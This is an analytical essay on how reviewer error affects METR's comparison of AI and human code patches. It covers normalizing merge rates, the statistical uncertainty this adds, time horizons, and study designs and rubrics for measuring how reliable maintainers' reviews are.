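METR measured its approval rate on human patches and applied it to patches from five AI models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly extends a measurement, but from AI work to human work. Its researchers used a sample built around AI reviews to measure how well an AI judge could tell whether pairs taken from different peer reviews were similar. They then applied the judge's error rates to pairs of human reviews too, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption".

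Sometimes the numbers show that an error rate doesn't fit. In a second analysis of the sildenafil trial, Cappelleri and Chambers counted the men who had improved by at least four points on the questionnaire. An earlier study had found that this criterion detects 74% of real improvements, but 76% of the treated men met it. The formula gave 116.5 improved patients in a group of 112. A normalized score above 100% can be a similar warning, although it may just mean the AI patches are better than the golden ones.

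Hiding the source of the patches helps, but it does not guarantee equal error rates. Goldstein and colleagues consider unequal rates the most defensible assumption when the evidence leaves any doubt. One reason they give is that dividing a continuous quantity into categories can produce unequal error rates, even if nobody knows which group an item belongs to. Reviewers make this kind of division when they approve or reject a patch.

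### When quality is a matter of degree

Reviewers seldom reject an excellent patch or approve a useless one. Most of their mistakes are on borderline work, so their error rates depend on how much of the work is borderline. In medicine this is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares hospital patients who clearly have an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and wrongly flags 3% of people without one. In the general population, which includes many unclear cases, the same test detects 72% and wrongly flags 8%.

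The 68% comes from finished patches that had been through review. An AI system's acceptable patches are first attempts, so they may be closer to the borderline. Reviewers would then approve fewer than 68% of them, and dividing by 68% would leave the AI's score too low. Its unacceptable patches pass the tests, so many of them may be near the borderline too. Reviewers would then approve quite a few of them, and dividing would make the score too high.

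An alternative is to drop the two categories and assume that a reviewer approves a patch when

quality + error > bar,

where the bar is the reviewer's standard and the error varies from one review to the next along a bell curve. To begin with, suppose all the golden patches are equally good and all the AI patches are equally good, but not as good as the golden ones. For 68% of golden patches to pass, their quality must be 0.47 standard deviations of the error above the bar. For 34% of AI patches to pass, theirs must be 0.41 below it. The two groups are therefore 0.88 standard deviations apart.

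This comparison needs no division, because the bar cancels when we subtract one distance from the other. The 0.88 means that if a reviewer scored one golden patch and one AI patch, the golden patch would get the higher score about 73% of the time.

Now suppose the reviewers become half a standard deviation stricter or more lenient, while the patches stay the same:

| Reviewers | Golden patches approved | AI patches approved | Normalized score | Distance between groups |
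|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter | 49% | 18% | 37% | 0.88 |
| As in the example | 68% | 34% | 50% | 0.88 |
| More lenient | 83% | 53% | 64% | 0.88 |

The normalized score ranges from 37% to 64%, although neither the AI system nor the human contributors have changed. A stricter standard lowers the approval rate proportionally more for AI patches than for golden patches, because more of the golden patches exceed the standard by a wide margin.

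In this simple version, reviewers approve 34% of AI patches even though none reaches their bar. In reality, patches within each group differ in quality. If these real differences and reviewer error contribute equally to the variation in scores, the approval rates imply that 75% of golden patches and 28% of AI patches truly reach the bar. The share for AI patches is below the raw score of 34%, so dividing by the re-approval rate moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Random errors pull approval rates towards 50%, so they raise low scores as well as lowering high ones.

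One could object that the reviewers' bar is too high, since their projects merged all the golden patches. Lowering the standard for "acceptable" changes the answer a great deal:

| Golden patches that count as acceptable | AI patches that count as acceptable | AI share as a percentage of golden share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% (the reviewers' own bar) | 28% | 38% |
| 85% | 42% | 49% |
| 95% | 66% | 69% |

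Under the most lenient standard, two thirds of the AI patches are acceptable, so the 50% we get by dividing by the re-approval rate is too low. Every row is consistent with the same approvals and rejections, so the acceptable share depends on the choice of standard as well as on the reviewers' decisions.

This model assumes that quality follows a bell curve in each group, but an AI system may produce a mixture of very good patches and completely broken ones. The model suits patches that passed METR's tests better than those that failed. Among patches that passed, maintainers approved about 40% of the AI ones and 68% of the golden ones, which puts the groups about 0.7 standard deviations apart. That standard deviation combines variation in quality with reviewer error, so the gap is larger when measured in reviewer error alone.

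METR's data can't show which model is closer to the truth, but the near misses among the rejected golden patches suggest that quality is a matter of degree.

### The case for dividing

A raw score of 34% also depends on assumptions, because it equals the share of acceptable patches only if reviewers make no mistakes or their mistakes happen to cancel out. If they made no mistakes, 32% of the golden patches would have to be unacceptable, which is hard to believe. Reporting the raw score as the system's success rate treats every rejection as the AI's fault. If reviewers approve 68% of acceptable patches, a system that wrote only acceptable patches would seem to fail about a third of the time.

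Division also removes at least part of the strictness that affects both kinds of work. Suppose a second group of reviewers approves 90% of golden patches and 45% of AI patches. Someone who saw only the raw scores might conclude that the AI system had improved from 34% to 45%, but both groups approve its patches half as often as golden patches. If approval depends only on whether a patch is acceptable, and reviewers approve no bad work, division removes this shared strictness completely. In the model with a bar, division removes only some of the strictness. The AI system's raw score almost triples between the stricter and the more lenient reviewers, while its normalized score rises by about 70%.

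Reviewers approved the system's work half as often as the golden patches, whether or not the four statements are true. But taking the 50% as the share of the system's work that is acceptable depends on all four being true.

Even for that purpose, the divided score can be more accurate than the raw score. If the other assumptions behind division hold and reviewers approve 5% of unacceptable work, the true share is 46%, which is much closer to the divided score of 50% than to the raw score of 34%. The two scores are equally far off when the false approval rate is about 9%, and above that the raw score is closer. The rate for METR's maintainers could be higher or lower than 9%.

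## How division changes gaps, trends and time horizons

METR's maintainers approved 32 of 47 golden patches, or 68%, but another random half of the golden patches could easily have given a rate several points higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Even if a raw score of 34% is exact, dividing it by rates in that range gives anything from 43% to 63%.

The published error bars don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. To estimate how much the AI scores could vary by chance, METR resampled the AI patches many times but divided by the same 68% each time.

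### Carrying the error through

When two independent estimates are divided, their relative errors combine by Pythagoras's rule:

(SE of normalized score / normalized score)² ≈ (SE of raw score / raw score)² + (SE of re-approval rate / re-approval rate)²,

where SE is the standard error. A raw score of 34% on 95 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points, or 14% of the score. The re-approval rate has a standard error of 6.8 points, or 10% of the rate. Together they make about 17%, so the normalized score of 50% has a standard error of 8.7 points. It would be 7.1 points if the 68% were exact.

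The two estimates are probably not independent, because the same four people judged both kinds of patch. If METR happened to recruit strict maintainers, both rates would be low, and part of the error would cancel in the division. The full formula accounts for this by subtracting 2 × covariance / (raw score × re-approval rate) from the right-hand side.

A joint bootstrap accounts for the covariance automatically. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping each task's AI patches and golden patch together, then recalculates both rates and divides one by the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. METR drew individual patches instead, which treats five solutions to the same bug as unrelated.

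In a post on the assumptions behind its time horizons, METR (2026) describes using a more careful version, which draws families of similar tasks first, then tasks within each family, then separate attempts at each task. Doing the same for the maintainers' decisions would mean drawing reviewers first, but four reviewers are too few to show how much reviewers in general differ.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how error in another human baseline, the time people need for METR's tasks, affects AI systems' results. METR treats these times as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty widened the results' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would have a much larger effect, moving the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 68% could also contain a systematic error. Reviewing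 more golden patches would reduce the random error but would not show whether all four maintainers were unusually strict.

### The gap in percentage points

The averages of about 58% for the tests and 23% for the maintainers follow from METR's two gaps. If *M* is the average raw score from maintainers, division raises it to *M* / 0.681 and shrinks the gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. The difference is 10.7 points, so

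*M* / 0.681 − *M* = 10.7,

which gives an *M* of 22.8%. The normalized average is then 33.5%, and the automated average is 57.7%. These are back-calculated figures, but they agree well with METR's counts. The five models made 475 attempts, of which METR excluded about 2% because the files were corrupted, and 265 patches passed the tests. That is about 57%.

The normalized gap would be 15 points if the true re-approval rate were 54%, and 29 points if it were 80%. It would disappear only at a rate of about 40%, the share of test-passing AI patches that the maintainers approved. If that were also their true approval rate for golden patches, they would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of approving 32 or more out of 47.

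METR gives the normalized gap a standard error of 2.7 points. Including the error in the 68% raises this to about 4.3 points, if the two errors are independent, and widens the 95% interval from 19–29 points to 16–33. The maintainers' scores are still clearly lower than the automated ones, but the size of the gap is much less certain than METR reports.

Comparisons between AI models are safer, because dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change their ratio. If one model has a raw score of 20% and another has 30%, the second score is 1.5 times the first both before and after the division. An error in the 68% changes all the normalized scores by the same factor, so it cannot change their order.

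### Trends in points and in proportion

METR also fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the models' release dates. The automated score rose faster than the maintainers' score, by 15.5 points per year before division (standard error 4.6) and 9.6 points per year after it (standard error 5.5). The difference after division is significant only at the 10% level.

Dividing every score by 0.68 multiplies the slope of the line by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. The same algebra as before gives the separate slopes:

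| Score | Average | Gain per year | Gain as a share of the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated tests | 57.7% | 28.1 points | 49% |
| Maintainers, raw | 22.8% | 12.6 points | 55% |
| Maintainers, normalized | 33.5% | 18.5 points | 55% |
| At least 80% of the way to a mergeable patch, raw | 33.9% | 15.8 points | 47% |

Division raises the maintainers' average score and its yearly gain by the same factor, so the last column doesn't change. Proportionally, the maintainers' score grew about as fast as the automated one, as did the more lenient score based on progress ratings.

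The difference of 9.6 points a year is weak evidence that AI systems improved more slowly at writing mergeable code than at passing tests. If maintainers had approved the same 40% of test-passing patches from every model, the automated score would still have gained about 12 points a year more than the normalized score, because it was higher to begin with. The measured difference is slightly smaller than that.

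Percentage points are still the better measure for some purposes. For every 100 bugs, about 28 more of the models' fixes passed the tests each year, while maintainers would have merged about 13 more. Someone planning a project's workload needs the merge figure, since division doesn't increase the number of mergeable patches.

Excluding GPT-5, the only one of the five models that didn't lead the field when it came out, reduces the difference after division to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Removing one model should not more than double the standard error, and METR doesn't explain why it did. But even if the true standard error were half as large, 4.1 points could easily be due to chance.

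The direction of the difference also varies by project. The automated score gained 21.4 more points a year than the normalized score in Sphinx and 23.7 more in pytest, but 12.1 fewer in scikit-learn. The standard errors range from 7.6 to 10.5 points.

### A claim that nothing improved

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further than METR. It argues that the merge rates show no improvement since early 2025 and concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

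The post compares three ways of describing the five merge rates: a rising line, a single step upwards around the end of 2024, and a constant. It leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the other four, and measures the error in predicting the one left out. The constant predicts best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line. Dividing all the merge rates by 0.68 would multiply each of these errors by about 2.2 and leave their order unchanged.

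Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 11 points for the line and 10 for the constant. With only five models, that is a small difference to base a conclusion on.

The test also penalizes a rising line because of the models' release dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, eight months before the next model, and the other four came out within about seven months of one another. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it has to extend a line fitted to the other four far back in time. With these dates, that line misses Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about six times as much as a line fitted to all five models does. For the constant, the factor is only 1.25.

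The data also could not clearly show whether progress stopped in 2025. At METR's average raw trend of 12.6 points a year, the merge rate would rise by about 7.5 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. With 95 tasks per model, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so the results are compatible with no progress, steady progress, or progress well above the average trend.

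The phrase "over a year" also goes beyond the measurements, which end with a model from September 2025. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that newer models may be better and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. The post is right that METR's five merge rates don't establish a rising trend by themselves, but with so little data, the lack of a clear trend isn't evidence that the models didn't improve.

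### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

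To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half.

For the merge study, METR took the task lengths from SWE-bench Verified, which gives only ranges such as 15 minutes to an hour. It fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions:

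| AI model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR concludes that the tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon roughly sevenfold.

### Two different 50% bars

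The 8-minute time horizon almost certainly comes from raw decisions. METR describes fitting the curve to the maintainers' merge decisions and doesn't mention dividing by 68% at this step. This type of curve also requires a yes or a no for each patch, and dividing a yes by 0.68 would give 147% success.

The two horizons use different standards. All golden patches pass the tests, so a 50% pass rate is half the rate for merged human work. Maintainers approve only 68% of golden patches, so a 50% approval rate is about 74% of the rate for merged human work. For an equal comparison, the maintainer horizon should use an approval rate of 34%, which is half of 68%.

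METR gives a formula for moving the bar. The length of task at which a system succeeds with probability *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

With a *p* of 0.34, the expression in the first pair of brackets is 1.94. The new horizon depends on how steep the curve is, which METR doesn't report for the merge study, so here are three possibilities for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Steepness (β) | Maintainer horizon at 34% approval | Test horizon is longer by a factor of |
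|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 11 minutes | 4.5 |
| 1 | 16 minutes | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 24 minutes | 2.1 |

METR's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, imply a steepness of about 0.6 on METR's own set of tasks. The model's 50% horizon there was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 70 minutes. The curve for the merge study may be steeper or flatter. In all three rows, the higher bar explains part of the sevenfold difference, but the horizon based on maintainers' decisions is still shorter.

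It would be better to build the re-approval rate into the curve from the start. METR has tried something similar for its usual tasks, multiplying the whole curve by 0.995 because AI systems occasionally fail even trivial ones. With maintainers as judges, the multiplier could be 0.68:

chance of approval = 0.68 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

Now *h* is the length at which maintainers approve 34% of the system's patches. The ordinary curve must approach 100% for very short tasks, so a few rejections of trivial fixes can distort the whole fit. METR tested this sensitivity by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could drop more steeply, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

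A multiplier of 0.68 assumes that maintainers re-approve short and long golden patches equally often, but a longer change gives a reviewer more to object to. If maintainers re-approve 80% of short golden patches and 50% of long ones, the bar should be 40% for short tasks and 25% for long ones. The sample of 47 patches is too small to estimate such a difference well.

If maintainers approve faultless work 68% of the time, no system, however capable, can have an 80% horizon. A post by METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons describes how faulty tasks cause the same problem. If mistakes in a benchmark kept every model's score at or below 98%, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

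### How much a ratio of horizons means

Even with equal bars, a ratio of horizons can make a modest difference in performance look large. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. A system can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

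Most of the distance between 8 and 50 minutes lies in this flat region. Fithian used METR's main task set, not SWE-bench Verified, so the region might be elsewhere for bug fixes. If it is similar, the sevenfold ratio exaggerates how much harder it is to satisfy a maintainer than to pass the tests. The difference between average scores of 23% and 58% is easier to interpret.

Horizons are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on its main tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The merge study adds to the uncertainty because most of its tasks are of similar length, and METR often had to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it crossed 50%. One of its charts gives the average difference between the two kinds of horizon as 27.5 hours, but the unit must be minutes, because the ten horizons above differ by 27.4 minutes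 on average.

The merge study also can't show whether horizons grow more slowly when maintainers judge the work. METR's best estimate is that the horizon doubles 9.8 months faster when measured by tests than by maintainers' judgments, but the 95% interval runs from 158 months faster to 2 months slower. METR says the interval is so wide that it is hard to take seriously.

These horizons also describe old models. By May 2026, METR was warning that its main task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

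### When the re-approval rate varies

METR pooled the golden patches from three projects, but maintainers of one project may be much stricter than those of another. Suppose reviewers judge the same number of patches in two projects:

| | Golden patches approved | AI patches approved | Divided by the project's own rate | Divided by 68% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict project | 50% | 15% | 30% | 22% |
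| Lenient project | 86% | 52% | 60% | 76% |
| Both together | 68% | 33.5% | 45% (average) | 49% |

The overall result changes little, but dividing both projects' scores by 68% exaggerates the difference between them. The AI system seems more than three times as successful in the lenient project, but relative to merged human work it is only twice as successful. An unusually strict maintainer could inflate pytest's large gap in the same way.

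Using a separate rate for each project would remove this distortion but add a lot of random error. If the 47 golden patches were spread evenly, each project would have about 16. Eleven approvals out of 16 give a rate of 69%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 86%. A compromise, called partial pooling, is to estimate each project's rate from its own patches but pull it towards the overall rate, more strongly when the project has fewer patches.

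Differences between reviewers matter even within one project. Two maintainers split the scikit-learn patches at random, so the stricter one may by chance have judged more patches from one model than from another. If so, dividing every model's score by the same rate, even scikit-learn's own, would leave that model's score too low.

### Standards that drift

A re-approval rate can also go out of date. Suppose reviewers this year approve 34% of an AI system's patches and 68% of golden patches (merged human work). A few years later, stricter reviewers approve 27% of the same AI patches and 54% of the same golden patches. Someone who still divides by 68% will report that the system fell from 50% to 40%, although reviewers approved its patches half as often as golden patches both times.

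Drift during the study can't easily explain METR's trend, because each wave of reviews mixed patches from different models. Drift would be a serious problem for anyone who added new models later and still divided by 68%. METR expects that standards in open-source projects may shift substantially as AI systems write and review more of the code.

Attitudes towards AI work may change separately from standards for code in general. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI system had written the change and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 more willing. The question about AI work always came second and specified an explanation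 from a human, so these figures probably overstate the effect of authorship alone.

METR's maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, which should have limited any reluctance to accept AI code. When reviewers do know, growing suspicion of AI code could lower the normalized score from one year to the next even if the code stayed the same.

Written criteria can keep a standard fixed for longer. In FrontierCode, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, all models tested on the same version are judged by the same conditions, which maintainers wrote. Epoch AI lists versions 1.1 and 2.0 separately, so any change in the conditions between them isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

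## How to measure and report reviewer error

Further reviews could replace most of the assumptions behind a normalized score with measurements. Each of these designs answers a different question:

| Design | What it measures | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mix faulty patches in with the golden ones | False approval rate | Someone has to write or verify the faulty patches |
| Include human patches that the project once rejected | How well the first decision predicts the second | Many old rejections had nothing to do with the code |
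| Have two or more people review each patch | Disagreement between reviewers and, with further assumptions, both error rates | At least twice as much reviewing |
| Give the same reviewer the same patch months later | Occasion noise | A long wait, and some reviewers will remember the patch |
| Show an AI patch and a human patch side by side | Which is better, however strict the reviewer | Neither patch may be good enough to merge |
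| Submit patches to live projects | What projects really merge | Maintainers' time, some risk to users, and little hope of hiding who wrote what |
| Let AI systems and people revise their work | The quality of the finished patch and the effort it took | Several rounds of review for each patch |

### Faulty patches and rejected patches

To measure the false approval rate, an evaluator needs patches that are known to be bad. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) nearly provides these in a side check, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests. METR used the check to judge the tests. If we instead assume the tests were right, the maintainers approved a bad patch on only one of 27 problems, which suggests that they rarely approve bad work. In the main study, however, they saw only patches that had passed the tests, and faults in those are harder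 to spot.

Planted patches should therefore pass the ordinary tests too. Lu and colleagues had programmers write something similar for FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark. The programmer who created each task tried to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. An evaluator could mix patches like these with the golden ones. The evaluator would need a fair number of them, because even if reviewers reject all of 30 faulty patches, the false approval rate could still be as high as 10%. Invented faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so it would help to add AI patches that passed the tests and later proved wrong.

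Human patches that a project once rejected are easier to find. If maintainers approved 68% of golden patches and 20% of the rejected ones, the project's earlier decisions would predict the new ones well, but they would predict little if maintainers approved 60% of the rejected patches. Evaluators should choose pull requests whose reviewers objected to the code itself, since many others were closed as duplicates or for inactivity. The 20% would not be a false approval rate, because some of the rejected patches were probably good.

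### Why two reviews of one group are not enough

Planted patches are needed even if two people review everything, because agreement between the reviewers gives some information about their errors, but not enough.

Let *T* be the true approval rate and *F* the false approval rate, and suppose that both reviewers have the same rates. Any patch then has a chance *x* of approval that is either *T* or *F*, so (*x* − *T*)(*x* − *F*) = 0, or

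*x*² = (*T* + *F*) × *x* − *T* × *F*.

If the reviewers' errors are independent, *x*² is the chance that both approve the patch. Averaging over all the patches in a group gives

share that both approve = (*T* + *F*) × approval rate − *T* × *F*.

One group of patches provides one equation of this kind, which has two unknowns. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 golden patches. Each approves 68, and they both approve the same 58. All of these explanations fit:

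| Acceptable golden patches | True approval rate | False approval rate | Acceptable AI patches | AI patches that both would approve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 85% | 0% | 40% | 29% |
| 70% | 90% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| 60% | 96% | 26% | 11% | 16% |
| 53% | 100% | 32% | 3% | 13% |

The last two columns assume that each reviewer approves 34% of an AI system's patches. The acceptable share of the AI system's work is between 3% and 40%, depending on the row, and more golden patches would not narrow the range.

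A second review of the AI patches would. Each row predicts a different number of AI patches that both reviewers approve, so counting them shows which row is right. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

*T* + *F* = difference in the share that both approve / difference in approval rate.

If both reviewers approve 22% of the AI patches, this ratio is (58 − 22) / (68 − 34), or about 1.06, which matches the row with rates of 90% and 16%. With 47 golden patches and 95 AI patches, the estimated acceptable share of 24% would have a standard error of about 8 points.

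The method comes from medicine. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that giving two tests to two groups of people can reveal the error rates of both tests, even if nobody knows who is ill. With one group, there are five unknowns: two separate error rates for each test and the share of people who are ill. The results provide only three independent numbers, such as the shares who test positive on both tests, on only the first and on only the second. A second group adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own share of ill people, which makes six of each. Adding a third test would also solve the problem for a single group.

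Applied to code review, the method has four conditions:

- The two groups have different shares of acceptable work.
- Reviewers approve acceptable work more often than unacceptable work.
- Each reviewer's error rates are the same for both groups.
- The two reviewers' errors are independent.

The third is doubtful if one group is human work and the other is AI work. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing patches from a weak AI model with patches from a strong one, which gives the reviewers' error rates on AI work without golden patches. The two models' approval rates need to be far apart because the formula divides by the difference between them.

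Borderline patches break the fourth condition. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of clearly good patches, 55% of those just above the line, 35% of those just below it and 5% of clearly bad ones. Half of the acceptable patches and half of the unacceptable ones are borderline, so the true approval rate is 75% and the false approval rate is 20%. Two reviewers will tend to stumble over the same patches, and they will agree more often than two people with independent errors would. The method mistakes this extra agreement for accuracy:

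| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| True approval rate | 75% | 82% |
| False approval rate | 20% | 16% |
| Acceptable golden patches | 90% | 81% |
| Acceptable AI patches | 40% | 39% |

In this example, the estimate for the AI patches is nearly right, but the one for the golden patches is nine points too low. With other mixtures of patches, the AI estimate could be the inaccurate one. Adding a third or fourth AI model doesn't reveal the error if every group has the same mixture of clear and borderline cases, because all the groups then fit the same wrong equation.

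METR's maintainers rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10. Such ratings might help an evaluator check whether two reviewers' disagreements are concentrated in the patches where both were unsure. If so, the estimated error rates are probably too low. A shared preference, such as a dislike of long functions, also leads reviewers to make similar errors. Detecting that requires an outside standard, such as a much longer investigation of a random sample of the patches.

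### How many reviewers to use

Extra reviewers also make each verdict more reliable. Let *r* be the reliability of one reviewer, so that quality accounts for a share *r* of the variance in scores and error for 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* independent reviewers leaves the variance in quality unchanged and divides the variance from error by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*) = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

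This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Researchers often regard 0.75 as good reliability, and solving for *k* at that level gives

*k* = 3 × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.25, this is 3 × 0.75 / 0.25, or nine reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues collected values from published studies of grant review, which imply between six and 15:

| Reviews | Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
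|---|---:|---:|
| National Science Foundation, lowest value | 0.17 | 15 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 9 |
| A Norwegian funder, after an attempt to raise agreement | 0.29 | 8 |
| National Science Foundation, highest value | 0.37 | 6 |

Even with nine reviewers per item, many decisions would be unstable. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the items pass, a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.25 approves about 58% of the items that another such reviewer approved. For panels of nine such reviewers, the figure rises to about 77%. It is still well below 100% because many items lie close to the pass mark.

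An evaluator who only wants an AI system's average score should usually spend money on more items rather than on second reviews. If single-reviewer reliability is 0.25, reviewing 100 items twice gives an average with a standard error about 12% larger than reviewing 200 items once. Second reviews are mainly useful for measuring error, so a random subset of the items is enough. Dividing the work among as many qualified reviewers as possible also makes the result depend less on a few strict reviewers.

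Some second reviews can go back to the original reviewer after several months. Suppose the original reviewers repeat 88% of their approvals, while colleagues confirm only 70%. About 12 points of the colleagues' 30-point shortfall would then come from reviewers being inconsistent with themselves, and the other 18 from differences between reviewers. Training or clearer rules might reduce the 18 points, but would have less effect on the 12.

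### Comparisons, live decisions and revisions

Asking a reviewer to compare two patches for the same problem removes the effect of a strict or lenient standard, as in GDPval's comparisons of office work. METR's data would suit this method because every golden patch has AI patches that address the same bug. But the golden patch is already in the project, and a maintainer who recognises it knows which one to prefer. Paying other programmers to solve the problem afresh would be safer.

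Old pull requests have another weakness as test material, because the merged code doesn't always match the problem description, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes. In a live project, the maintainer can explain what they want when the description is unclear. An evaluator could take new issues from projects that have agreed to take part, and toss a coin to decide whether an AI system or a person attempts each one. The evaluator would record whether the project merges the result, how much of the maintainers' time it takes, and whether the code needs fixing within, say, six months. Merge decisions have real stakes, but they measure how useful a contribution is to one project under its current rules, so the evaluator would have to count rejections for duplicated or unwanted work separately.

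Allowing revisions would change what the score means. If maintainers approve 34% of one AI system's patches at first and 80% after a round of comments, that system may be more useful than one that starts at 40% and never improves. If a study compares how long AI systems and people take to finish a patch, as METR suggests, both should get the same number of rounds. The study should count reviewers' time as well as contributors', because a system that needs six rounds of comments to fix a small bug may take more of a maintainer's time than it saves.

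### Written rubrics

Reviewers often disagree because they look for different things or weigh the same fault differently. A rubric settles both in advance with a written list of criteria and a weight for each. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews are more likely to improve reliability than efforts to change reviewers' behaviour, but they expect only small gains.

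FrontierCode attempts to write such criteria for code. Lu and colleagues worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who divided the criteria into "blockers" and "non-blockers". A patch that fails a blocker, such as a requirement to leave unrelated files alone, would not be merged. Non-blockers, such as readability, affect the score but not the decision. Programs check whatever they can, and a language model judges the style. For example, programs run the AI system's own tests on the old code, and any that pass are worthless because they would not have caught the bug.

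The authors tested their rubrics by trying to cheat them and by writing a valid solution that differed from the reference one. If that solution failed, the rubric was too rigid. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores were spread out. Most studies never test their reviewers this way. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere in the same post the 81% refers to all misclassifications.

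One of their examples shows how a rubric may lose validity. The task was to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the patch failed a blocker because the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper. This objection is sensible because someone might later change where the helper sends its output. Another maintainer might still have merged the patch and changed those lines afterwards.

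Several reviewers might have disagreed about that patch, but under the rubric, every such patch fails. Part of the gain in consistency therefore comes from applying one maintainer's opinion every time, which turns a difference in taste between reviewers into a fixed bias. A rubric can also miss faults or penalise clever solutions that its author did not foresee.

A rubric can be more valid than a hurried review. For example, Cognition added thoroughness criteria to FrontierCode 2.0, so if the same bug exists in two places and the prompt mentions only one, the AI system should fix both. A hurried reviewer might check only the one mentioned in the prompt.

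Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any patch that meets their criteria, but they give no figure for agreement between maintainers. The claim may not hold, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of golden patches. Lu and colleagues could test it by giving a mix of passing and failing patches to maintainers who did not write the rubric.

A stricter rubric also changes scores in much the same way as a stricter reviewer. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition published these scores in October 2026:

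| AI model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | New score as a share of the old |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

Claude Opus 5.5's score was 1.2 times Kimi K3's on the old version and 2.6 times on the new one. The tasks and the criteria both changed, so these figures don't show how much of the increase comes from each. Epoch AI notes that Cognition also publishes a pass rate, the share of patches that meet every blocker. This rate is closer to a merge decision than the weighted score is.

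### Guidance on human baselines

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends using human baselines to show whether an AI system's score of, say, 10% is strong or weak. It also recommends that the baselines be statistically robust. METR's baseline of 47 golden patches does not meet this standard, because the interval around the 68% is about 26 points wide.

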